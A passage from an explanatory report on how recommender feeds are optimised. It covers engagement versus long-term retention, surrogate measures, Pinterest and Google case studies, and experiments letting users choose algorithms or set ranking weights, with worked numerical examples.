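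Questions about a person's life as a whole are less closely tied to any single post and even harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Under the two-standard-error rule, a platform would need answers from about 3,200 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 80,000 in each group to detect a difference of 0.01.

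In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants mostly blamed this gap on ranking that put engagement ahead of quality. When they put together a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But choosing what someone else should read is easier than sticking to those choices oneself. The researchers also recruited only people who showed the gap, so the results don't show how common it is.

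### Where engagement is a fair guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does little harm when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Let α be the highest moreishness on offer, and let every item's average value lie within β of some typical value v₀. The feed with the most engagement then falls short of the best feed by at most

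2β × (items viewed in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both 0.05, a typical value of 2 and five items viewed, the shortfall is at most about 0.6, while the best feed gives a net benefit of about 5. If moreishness could reach 0.8, the limit would be 8.7, which is too high to rule out losing the whole benefit. A library of reference articles probably meets the conditions better than an endless feed of short videos.

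The kind of engagement also matters. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of academic and industry experts, a purchase or a long comment is a clearer sign of what someone wants than a click, a like or passive scrolling. Workshop participants found that behaviours requiring effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, tended to improve retention more. The results on replies are a reason for caution about treating effort as a sign of value, since angry replies take effort too.

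A platform can survey a small random sample to check, for each type of content, whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. It can keep using its plentiful behavioural data for the types where they do, and give engagement less weight for the rest. Twitter's ranking might have passed such a check overall but failed it for politics.

Surveys taken straight after a session can still miss effects that take months to appear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to withhold design changes from a group of users for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let outsiders audit them. A year would have been long enough to detect YouTube's reversal, but Facebook's has been reported only at the two-year mark.

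## Optimising for outcomes that arrive late

A company can withhold a design change from some of its users for a year and compare them with everyone else to help judge the change. But a feed also has to choose each post immediately, before next year's outcome is known.

### Why retention isn't just another objective

Retention is slower and rarer than clicks, though a system could seemingly predict it and rank by it in the same way. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million occasional users of a recommendation platform with billions of users. Five months later, 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors. In a longer sample, the median time for that change was 14 weeks. Some people changed in under a month, while others went back and forth between occasional and frequent visits.

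A user may see thousands of recommendations before starting to visit more often. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *PrefRec* that nobody can know which of them led to the increase. A system that learns only from changes in visiting gets no feedback on most of what it shows.

By the two-standard-error rule, a platform needs to show each of two posts about 4,200 times to tell a 6% click rate from a 5% one. Suppose 60% of people still use the service after a year, and seeing one particular post raises that to 60.01%. The platform would need about 192 million people who saw the post and another 192 million who didn't to detect that difference. It would also have to wait a year, by which time the post would be out of date.

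### When an early measurement can stand in for a late one

The usual way round the delay is to use a surrogate. Chetty, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method for public policy, where the effect of a childhood programme on lifetime earnings can take decades to appear. An analyst uses past data to build a model that predicts the late outcome from several early ones, then applies it to a new experiment:

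estimated late effect = average prediction with the change − average prediction without it

For early measurements to correctly predict a change's effect on a late outcome, the change must affect that outcome only through them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, says the early outcomes must "fully" mediate the long-term effect. The early measurements must also influence the late outcome, not just share a cause with it, and the relationship between them in past data must still hold for the new change.

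*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a surrogate can fail. A company notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending notifications every seven days. Suppose 40% of people normally return on day 7. Of those, 60% are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Before | Predicted with notifications | Actual with notifications |
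|---|---|---|---|
| Return on day 7 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Active on day 60 | 36% | 44% | 32.4% |

The notifications bring back an extra 20% of people on day 7, and the model predicts the same 60% chance of staying for them as for the others who return. But they came only to see what the notification was about, so their chance of staying is still 20%, which alone would leave the day-60 figure at 36%. If the notifications also drive away one in ten of the people who would have stayed, the figure falls to 32.4%. The model predicted a gain of eight percentage points, but the company got a loss of almost four. The prediction was wrong because returning on day 7 had been a sign of interest rather than a cause of it, and because annoyance affected day 60 without reducing visits on day 7.

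A permanent change to a ranking system never strictly meets the condition, because it keeps affecting people after the early measurement. In practice the error may be small. Sigerson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and they thought the published literature overrepresents such reversals because they are interesting. They named content quality, aggressive money-making in games and some price tests as exceptions. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube involved content quality. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

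But two months is much shorter than a year, and agreement is likely if most experiments have little effect. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have less evidence on whether surrogates predict long-run harm.

The size of an effect often changes over time even when its direction doesn't. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up exponentially towards its final size, a one-week test shows only about 15% of it. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily users by 7% at first but by 2.5% in the long run. A company can therefore correctly conclude that a change helps but misjudge whether it helps enough to be worthwhile.

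Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same measure the company cares about later. More complex surrogates have to be learned from many long experiments, and noise can make a useless one look good. If chance puts more heavy users in one group, that group will score higher both early and late, even if the company changed nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and take the early result from one half and the late result from the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both.

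A company can also treat an early measurement as partial evidence about a later outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes methods that model early and late outcomes together, which lets a system use early signs without assuming that they predict the late outcome perfectly.

### Google's search for surrogates

Wang, Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, looked for early behaviours that distinguished the 2.3% of occasional users who became frequent users. They divided 20 weeks of records into two-week periods and measured how varied people's topics were, how often they returned to the same items, how much they finished and how soon they came back to each part of the service.

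Among people who became frequent visitors, the share of items they finished or spent a long time on rose from under 20% to 46%. But a surrogate has to predict the change in visiting, and a behaviour that rises at the same time may not predict it. The researchers therefore trained a model on only the first four weeks of data. When it compared a person who became a frequent visitor with one who didn't, it scored the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar amounts at the start, it did so between 57% and 63% of the time.

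Two behaviours were consistently among the best predictors: variety of topics and a short time between visits to the home page. The researchers measured variety by entropy,

D = −Σ p(i) × log p(i)

where p(i) is the share of a person's items that belong to topic i. They then multiplied the system's usual reward for a recommendation by e^(5 × change in D).

Suppose someone has watched eight cooking videos and two gardening videos, and each video has one topic. Another cooking video lowers D from 0.50 to 0.47, so the system multiplies the reward for that video by 0.88. The multiplier is 1.53 for another gardening video and 3.65 for a first video about astronomy. If the person doesn't watch the astronomy video, the system gets no reward for it, so it can't gain by showing unfamiliar topics that people ignore.

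In live tests, this reward increased a measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and both gains grew during the experiment. A separate test rewarded recommendations if people soon returned to the home page and watched something properly. Visits rose overall, mostly among people who had rarely visited before.

These tests are better evidence than the predictions because they show that increasing the behaviours also increased how often people visited. The "long-term user experience" in the paper's title means how often people come back, which the researchers call one specific aspect of it, so someone who had begun to check the service compulsively would count as a success.

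### Crediting earlier recommendations for later behaviour

Google tested its surrogates in a system that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, applied the method to the product feed of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They define the value of recommending an item as the expected total

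Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and γ the discount factor.

Suppose video A gives a reward of 1 and the person then leaves. Video B gives only 0.5, but the person goes on to watch four more videos worth 0.5 each. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), or about 2.05. A system that optimised only for the immediate reward would choose A.

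The system can learn from a sequence of recommendations before the sequence ends. It estimates the value of a recommendation as the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the best next recommendation. Once it has learned that people who start reading about sourdough tend to stay, it gives part of the credit to any recommendation that leads someone to sourdough.

Zou and colleagues included a reward for returning, equal to a constant divided by the time until the person's next visit. If the constant is one day, coming back after a day earns 1 and coming back after ten days earns 0.1. Everything the person saw beforehand gets a share of the credit, including posts that annoyed them. The system can identify the useful posts only by comparing many sequences, and it can still credit the wrong ones if it tends to show them to people who were going to return anyway.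 Attribution in advertising has the same weakness.

The discount factor, γ, also limits how far back credit reaches. If someone sees 200 items before their next visit, a γ of 0.9 leaves the first item with less than a billionth of the reward. A γ of 0.99 leaves it with 13%, but the system then has to separate that item's effect from the noise of the 199 that followed.

Learning by trial and error on real customers would mean showing them many bad recommendations, so Zou and colleagues trained their system using past records and a simulated customer. They tested it on artificial data and real shopping records.

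PrefRec replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. A "teacher", which can be a person or a program, compares the histories of two users and picks the better one. A model then learns rewards that make the preferred histories score higher:

P(history 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for each history. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Xue and colleagues call this learning from human preferences, but the preferences belong to the teacher, and in their example the teacher prefers users who visit more often and consume more each time. The users' own opinions of their feeds play no part in it.

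### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest is a service for finding and saving images, which it calls Pins. Opening a Pin leads to related Pins, and people often follow a chain of them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company ranked the Pins that start these chains by using what people do further along them. The researchers avoided full reinforcement learning because it needs a lot of data and is hard to adapt to different parts of the service.

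To find useful signals, the researchers looked at people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers took 174 measures of what people did on the day between these two periods, combined them into about a thousand measures, and trained a model to predict who would become more active. To qualify, a signal had to be visible during a session or soon after, and still predict later visits after they accounted for related signals.

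They measured behaviour in two ways. One ranked the amount of an activity against the person's own past. The other divided it by the number of Pins the person saw, then compared the result with their recent habits. Some signals changed sign:

| Behaviour | Link with later activity, by amount | Link with later activity, per Pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
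| Deep engagement with varied topics | Positive | Positive |
| Light engagement with varied topics | Positive | Negative |
| Clicking Pins | Positive | Negative |

People who scroll through more Pins also click more of them, so a high click count may only mean a lot of scrolling. Google's entropy reward doesn't distinguish light interest in many topics from deep interest in them, although it requires the person to consume each item.

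Pinterest also found that someone who opened and saved a Pin on the home feed viewed a further 7.8 feed pages on average, compared with 4.45 for someone who was only on the home feed. The median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. These are correlations, and a keen user might do all of these things without one causing another.

The company chose three kinds of reward:

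- **Deeper sessions.** A Pin earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with later actions discounted.
- **Shallow openings.** A Pin loses credit if people open it, leave almost at once and do nothing worthwhile afterwards.
- **New uses.** A Pin earns extra credit if someone engages with it and it is unlike all their established interests.

For the first two, the system predicts the reward for each Pin, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to the ranking score. The weight is negative for shallow openings. Pinterest chose the weights to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. For new uses, Pinterest instead doubled the weight of the relevant examples when training the model.

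The main tests ran on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. A session is "successful" if the person does at least one of several things, such as searching, saving or opening a Pin. Core users are the more regular users.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
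| Shallow openings | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly users by 0.1%. The reward for new uses increased downloads by 1.28% and the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest by 0.18%. When Pinterest added deeper-session rewards to other parts of the service, successful sessions rose by 0.15% for related Pins and 0.14% for notifications, and the share of searches that led to a useful action rose by 0.25%. The change to notifications also raised weekly users by 0.11%.

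The first version of Pinterest's penalty for shallow openings counted any opening shorter than one second as shallow. Overall results on the home feed improved, but Pinterest kept measuring and found that retention was falling among less regular users and that the home feed was taking activity away from other parts of the service. Less regular users often found something useful after an opening of little more than half a second, so the company lowered the threshold for them to 0.5 seconds. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both regular and less regular users, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

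All the published gains are statistically significant, but the longest test lasted only about a month, so they don't show what happens to retention over a year. The main measure is also rather generous, because a session can count as successful if someone opened a single Pin, even if they closed it so quickly that the ranking system would penalise it. The drop in hidden and reported Pins suggests that people were less annoyed, but otherwise the target is activity, and nobody asked users whether the extra time was worth it.

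### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

Google's work on search ads is an older example of a company changing its objective because of long experiments. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads become less likely to click on any ads. Good ads can have the opposite effect, which the researchers call "sightedness".

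A simple long test doesn't isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of showing more ads also changes with the season and with other updates. The researchers' first solution was to show a group of people the new ads for months and then give them the same ads as everyone else. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the group had learned, but the researchers had to wait until the end to measure it.

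They therefore added a second group and replaced its members every day. The new members normally saw the old ads and saw the new ones for that day only. On any given date, both groups saw the same kind of ads in the same season, so

learned effect on day t = clicking by the long-exposed group − clicking by that day's new group

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, give the standard way of combining the two parts:

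long-term effect = first-day effect + learned effect once it has settled

*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) quotes a formula from Google's research for the learned effect after time t: α(1 − e^(−βt)), where α is the effect's final size and β is the speed of learning. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% on the first day, but people gradually learn to click less, which eventually reduces revenue by 8%. If half of the learning happens in the first 30 days, the results are as follows.

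| Day | Learned effect | Total effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5.0% |
| 14 | −2.2% | +2.8% |
| 42 | −5.0% | 0 |
| 90 | −7.0% | −2.0% |
| Eventually | −8.0% | −3.0% |

A two-week test would favour the extra ads, although they lose money from the seventh week on.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main cause of the learning was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, including the pages those ads led to. Google could then predict the long-term effect of many changes from short tests, which made quality a surrogate learned from experiments. The predictions worked less well for changes to page design. Each long study took about three months, so even Google had few to learn from.

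In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to take account of the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business. Google (2023) gave the auction score in internal slides that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against it:

long-term value = bid × P(click) − blindness cost

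The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which greatly reduced the number of ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first. Revenue per thousand searches recovered after several weeks and total revenue after several months, and people made about 0.4% more searches. The change did more than protect users, because the minimum scores that kept out poor ads also affected what advertisers paid.

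Measuring clicks only among users who stay can hide the clicks lost when others leave. If each active user clicks ten ads with or without a change, the effect per active user is zero. But if the change reduces the share of users who stay from 80% to 70%, clicks per original user fall from eight to seven. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that put ads between programmes. Clicks rose in the first week and the long-term effect per active user was close to zero, but the total value of future clicks fell because more users left.

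Google's target was long-run revenue, which overlapped with users' interests because people who disliked the ads stopped clicking on them. That protects users less in a feed they use on impulse, because in the two-selves model someone can keep scrolling long after they have stopped benefiting.

### Asking people over months

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether a system benefits them, and can repeat the surveys to pick up opinions that form slowly. POPROX, a research project that sends people news recommendations by newsletter, surveys its readers every week. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a five-week rotation of questions, which covers each subject about ten times a year. Readers take part unpaid, and the researchers keep the surveys short to avoid asking too much of them. The researchers know of little or no published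 work that follows people's experience of a recommender over time or works out how long a change takes to have an effect.

A study on Facebook uses volunteers' feedback over several months to change how their feeds are ranked. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, written by some of the researchers, describes two years of work with Meta employees, several universities and non-profit groups. The article describes the study as work in progress and gives no results.

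Of the methods tried on large platforms, this comes closest to making the person's own judgement the objective. It can also adapt if people change their minds after using a feed for a while. But people who volunteer to give feedback for months probably care more about their feeds than most users do, and a platform would still have to decide what to show users who never answer.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

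The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms optimise for people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Each platform could choose its own method, but the institute prefers evidence from settings in which people state what they want. Without those, a platform could use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions of how other users would answer. Small groups could also study the question in depth and recommend priorities for everyone.

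The institute wants evidence that people have said they want the result, so a prediction that someone will engage wouldn't be enough by itself. Neither Google's surrogates nor Pinterest's rewards would meet that standard, even though both increased visits. Outside surveys would check the outcome by asking people whether they regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

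The institute accepts that few people use settings and that surveys reach a small part of the audience. Most people's feeds would therefore depend on predictions, and predictions of survey answers have been weak. The list of accounts someone follows is easier to get, but it can be years out of date, and following an account is itself a behaviour that a platform has to interpret.

Letting each platform choose its method makes the proposal workable for services as different as a music app and a social network, but it also lets a company choose whichever measure suits it, as former employees say Facebook did with its "good for the world" question. The regret surveys are meant to catch this, but the institute says only that "meaningful numbers" of users regretting their experience would signal failure. If 15% of users regret their time on a platform, the company and its critics could each claim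 that the survey supports them.

A defender of retention might also say that people wouldn't keep coming back to something that was bad for them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, think that higher retention should reflect some benefit to customers. They estimate that recommending only what is popular would reduce viewing by 12%, but they don't say precisely how much the current recommendations are worth to viewers, because that depends on why people watch more. The argument is stronger for Netflix than for a free feed, because Netflix customers have to decide whether the service is worth paying for, while someone who opens a free app many times a day may not be making a decision each time.

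## Users choosing among algorithms and setting weights

The Knight-Georgetown Institute prefers settings in which people state what they want to predictions of what they will do. Researchers have tested several such settings, mostly on film sites and X. In some experiments, people chose the objective, which defines a good recommendation. In others, they chose the algorithm that made the predictions, while what it predicted stayed the same. Most often, they set weights on several goals at once.

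### Four algorithms on a film site

Two experiments published in 2015 tested giving film viewers more control, and later work builds on both. In one, *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues gave existing users of MovieLens a menu of four algorithms, labelled with characters from role-playing games instead of their technical names. MovieLens is a non-commercial site where people rate films and get recommendations, and it is also the source of the public dataset in Amazon's demonstration.

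| Name on the menu | Description on the menu | How it predicts a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | "Non-personalized" | From average ratings |
| Bard | Based on points given to groups of films | From the groups the person favours |
| Warrior | Based on ratings | From the person's ratings of similar films |
| Wizard | Based on ratings | From patterns across everyone's ratings |

All four algorithms predict the rating a person would give a film. MovieLens ranked the films by the same rule whichever algorithm the person picked, with 90% of the score coming from the predicted rating and 10% from popularity. Users were therefore choosing how their ratings were predicted, while the objective stayed the same.

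The site randomly assigned each of 3,005 users to the Peasant, Warrior or Wizard recommendation algorithm and told them they could change it. Over the next five months, 748 of them (25%) tried another. Half of them made three changes or fewer. The typical switcher made the first change within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours. In the end, 72% of the switchers, or 18% of all users, settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with.

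Wizard was the most common final choice among users who switched algorithms, with Warrior fairly close behind. Users who started on Peasant were the most likely to switch, but they could see in the menu that it was non-personalised, so they may have been rejecting the idea of non-personalised recommendations rather than the films themselves. Warrior and Wizard had the same description, so the preference between them is better evidence about the recommendations, although some users may have chosen Wizard for its name.

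Ekstrand and colleagues recreated the first 24 recommendations that Peasant, Warrior and Wizard would have given each person. The three lists overlapped only partly, with about 54 different films out of a possible 72. Wizard predicted recent ratings most accurately and recommended the least popular films. But no measure of accuracy, popularity or variety predicted a person's final choice of algorithm any better than knowing which algorithm had produced each list. The age of the account, the number of ratings and the range of films a person had rated didn't help either, so MovieLens could not have used any of these measures to pick the right algorithm for each person automatically.

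Some of the same researchers had earlier asked people to compare ten-film lists from the methods behind Warrior and Wizard, and found no clear preference. Unfamiliar films put people off in that study, but on the live site more people chose Wizard, whose films were the least familiar. People may judge a list differently after using it for a while, which is a reason to be careful with the shorter experiments that follow.

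People who switched algorithms were more likely to come back at least a week later (83%, compared with 55% of the rest). Keen users are probably more likely both to try a new feature and to return, so this doesn't show that having a choice keeps people on a site. Among people who never switched, the algorithm they happened to start with made no detectable difference to whether they returned.

### Adjusting popularity and age

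In the other 2015 experiment, *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* by Harper, Xu and colleagues, users set weights. According to *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, by Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, users pressed buttons, deliberately labelled only "left" and "right", to change how much a film's popularity or age counted in the ranking.

A small change in such a weight can reorder a list. Suppose film A scores 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.40 for popularity, and film B scores 0.90 and 0.95. With MovieLens's usual 10% weight on popularity, A gets 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895 and B gets 0.810 + 0.095 = 0.905, so B ranks first. At 5%, A gets about 0.92 and B about 0.90, so A ranks first. Few people could say in advance whether they want 5% or 10%, but they can keep pressing a button until the list looks better.

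People rated the lists they had tuned more highly, though this could partly reflect satisfaction with something they had made themselves. They chose different settings, and no single setting worked equally well for everyone. They also complained that the controls were hard to use, which is unsurprising because the buttons weren't labelled with their effects. An advantage of omitting those labels was that nobody could favour a setting because its name sounded admirable.

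### A switch between two objectives

Few experiments let end users choose the objective. *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports one that ran for 53 days with 22 people, using a film recommender that kept each person's viewing history on their own device. Participants could switch at any time between a list that followed their tastes and one that was 60% chosen for genre variety and 40% for their tastes.

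People clicked on 65.4% of the recommendations in the first mode and 62.1% in the second, and Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when given the choice. The evidence is thin. If half of the 1,867 recommendations came from each mode, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, and an uneven split would make the difference even less certain. The paper also compares clicks within each mode, not how long people kept each mode on. A list built for variety should get fewer clicks, so a slightly lower click rate doesn't show that the people who chose it were disappointed.

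Participants changed their settings 248 times, about 11 times each, and rated the system 3.93 out of 5 on average. The settings included display options and explanations as well as the objective, so the count doesn't measure how often people switched between the two modes.

### Sliders for relevance, diversity and novelty

*Looks Can Be Deceiving* (Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto, 2023), a larger study, compared what people asked for with what they selected. In each of eight rounds, 106 participants saw two lists of film recommendations side by side. One list ranked films by predicted relevance alone, while the other also counted diversity and novelty. After each round, participants could change the second list's weights with three sliders that always added up to 100%.

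The system measured diversity as how much a film differed from those already on the list, based on which users had rated each one. Novelty was the share of users who had not rated the film. In every round, people selected the films they would consider watching that night and gave each list one to five stars. The researchers tested two ways of applying the weights, one in the first four rounds and the other in the last four, in random order.

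| List | Films selected, relative to films shown | Average stars |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.37 | 3.20 |
| User's weights, proportional method | 0.26 | 2.68 |
| User's weights, weighted average | 0.19 | 2.34 |

People did better by both measures with the list that ignored their weights. Even when choosing from the weighted lists, they favoured relevance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the films that the proportional method showed averaged 0.66 for diversity, while the ones people selected averaged 0.52.

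### Were the weights wrong, or the selections?

One explanation is that people overstated how much diversity they wanted. Those who gave diversity an above-median weight selected fewer films from the weighted lists than others did (2.5 on average, compared with 3.3) and gave those lists fewer stars. They could have corrected a bad initial guess by turning the slider down, but Dokoupil and colleagues found no sign that they did.

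Users may also have understood words such as "novelty" and "diversity" differently from how the system measured them. People who called their recommendations novel had received films with only slightly higher novelty scores than people who didn't. The difference in novelty scores was more than twice as large between people who called their recommendations diverse and people who didn't. What the software counted as novelty was apparently closer to what people meant by diversity, so someone who raised the "diversity" slider could have got more of something they hadn't asked for. People's answers about whether the films matched their interests also had no significant relation to the system's relevance scores.

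The other explanation is that the weights were sound but the selections were misleading. Suppose someone is in the mood for a comedy on 60% of evenings and a thriller on the other 40%, and selects every film that suits the mood. A list of ten comedies gets ten selections on comedy evenings and none on thriller evenings, an average of six. A list with five of each gets five selections every evening. Counting selections therefore favours the ten comedies, even though that list has nothing to suit the person's mood on 40% of evenings.

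Later rounds give this reading some support. Dokoupil and colleagues grouped people by the share of their selections in the first two rounds that came from the weighted lists. In the remaining rounds, the high-share group gave an average of 2.92 stars and the low-share group gave 2.61, although both selected about the same number of films. The researchers think that early variety made people more satisfied later. However, people chose for themselves whether to select varied films, and those who did may have been easier to please in general. All eight rounds also took place in one sitting, and the system never showed a film twice. A list based on relevance alone would therefore gradually run out of its best matches, which happens more slowly to someone who watches a film or two a week.

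The star ratings are harder to reconcile with the second reading. People rated each list as a whole, so they could reward variety in their ratings even if they couldn't through their selections, yet they rated the relevance-only list higher by half a star or more. The evidence favours the view that, over a single sitting, people asked for more diversity than they enjoyed, or for a different kind, but we can infer little from it about what they would prefer after a year.

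Both weighted lists used weights from the same sliders, but the proportional one received more selections and more stars. This difference also suggests that a person can ask for the right balance and still get a poor list because the system applies the weights badly.

### Four ways to set the same weights

If the sliders were the problem, another control might work better. In a 2024 follow-up, Dokoupil and colleagues gave 121 people one of four interfaces for the same three goals, over six rounds. The first had ordinary sliders. The second looked identical, but the system secretly multiplied the weight on relevance by 1.5 and then rescaled all the weights to total 100%, so a person who set relevance to 50% got 60%. The third asked whether people wanted more or less of each goal than last time, with five possible answers. The fourth gave people virtual coins to distribute among the goals with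 plus and minus buttons.

| Interface | Average weight on relevance | Share of films selected | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 51% | 32% | 2.74 |
| Sliders with a hidden boost | 62% | 31% | 2.95 |
| More or less than last time | 53% | 31% | 2.85 |
| Coins and buttons | 42% | 25% | 2.57 |

The coins did worst, apparently because people who used them put less weight on relevance, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. People still found the coins easy to use, so ease of use is a poor guide to whether a control gets people what they like. The other three interfaces performed about equally well. Dokoupil and colleagues tentatively recommend letting people ask for more or less than last time, mainly because people found that control's purpose and effects clearer.

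The hidden boost directly tests the first reading, that people had asked for too little relevance. If they had, quietly giving them more should have helped. It made no significant difference to selections or star ratings, and people with the ordinary sliders were more likely to say that the films matched their interests. Perhaps a shift from 50% to 60% is too small to notice. If so, a platform could also shift its users' weights by that much in its own favour without many of them noticing.

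Over the six rounds, the relevance-only lists again attracted more selections in total, 3,096 compared with 2,200. But their lead shrank, as people selected fewer films from them over time while selections from the weighted lists stayed about the same. People who said they understood the purpose of adjusting the weights rated the weighted lists more favourably relative to the others. The correlation was 0.31, so understanding accounts for about a tenth of the variation at most. Better explanations would probably help somewhat, but are unlikely to close the gap alone.

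### Ranking X by human values

Diversity and novelty are adequate for describing a list of films, but people may want a social feed to reflect broader values, such as kindness or respect for tradition. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set weights on 19 such values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for equality, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and power, tend to conflict.

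A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight(value) × rating(value)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a volunteer that rates 5 for caring scores 5. A colleague's post about a prize rates 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, so it scores 1 + 3 = 4. A boast that rates 4 for achievement and 5 for power scores 2 − 5 = −3 and drops towards the bottom. Tied posts keep the order X gave them. The formula can't express a condition, such as wanting posts about caring only when they concern politics.

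The model's ratings are imperfect, but people also disagree about what a post expresses. The model's ratings differed from the consensus of human raters by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points for a single human rater.

The researchers first tested whether people could tell that a feed had changed in the way they asked. In March 2025, 141 X users in the United States filled in a 57-question survey that identified their strongest values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's own feed, ranked them by one of those values and showed the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order. The two feeds had no labels and appeared in random positions. Each person said which feed contained more of the named value, then repeated the task with three other values.

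People were right 76.1% of the time, but some values were easier to spot than others. They were right 90% of the time for caring, 62% for acting independently, and 47% for avoiding upsetting others, which is no better than guessing.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people each built their own feed. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but different groups could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. Each person then had to pick out the feed ranked by their own settings, again without labels and with fresh posts. Accuracy was 63.4% overall, 72.6% for people who had moved one slider and 61.5% for those who had moved more.

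Since guessing is right half the time, these figures overstate how often people saw the difference. If a person either recognises the feed or guesses, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2

where r is the share of trials in which they recognise it, so r = 2 × accuracy − 1. That gives 52% for the first experiment, 45% for one slider and 23% for more than one. Moving a second slider therefore roughly halved recognition.

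After that, accuracy levelled off, with no significant decline for each additional slider. The researchers decided to compare one slider with several only after looking at the results, so the size of the drop is less certain than it looks. People still did better than chance with all 19 sliders. A designer choosing between five sliders and 19 would lose little accuracy by offering 19, at least on this test, although some people who had all 19 said there were too many.

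### How far the new feeds departed from X's order

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the two rankings for the 47 people who could move every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of posts, 0 when they agree on half and −1 when they agree on none. The average was 0.06, which means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs on average.

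The researchers take this to mean that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The order of the posts supports that, but a random shuffle would also produce a tau near zero. The result shows that the two rankings are largely unrelated, not that X works against its users' values. The comparison also covers only how X ordered posts it had already selected from a much larger pool. The value score ignores who wrote a post and whether the reader cares about the subject, both of which people might want a feed to consider.

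Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in the feeds as X ordered them. The feeds that people built had more of almost every value, because a post that expresses no values scores zero, but the largest increases were in posts about the welfare of others. People's slider settings matched their survey answers moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. The two needn't match perfectly, since someone can value obedience to the law without wanting to read about it often.

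### Recognising a feed and benefiting from it

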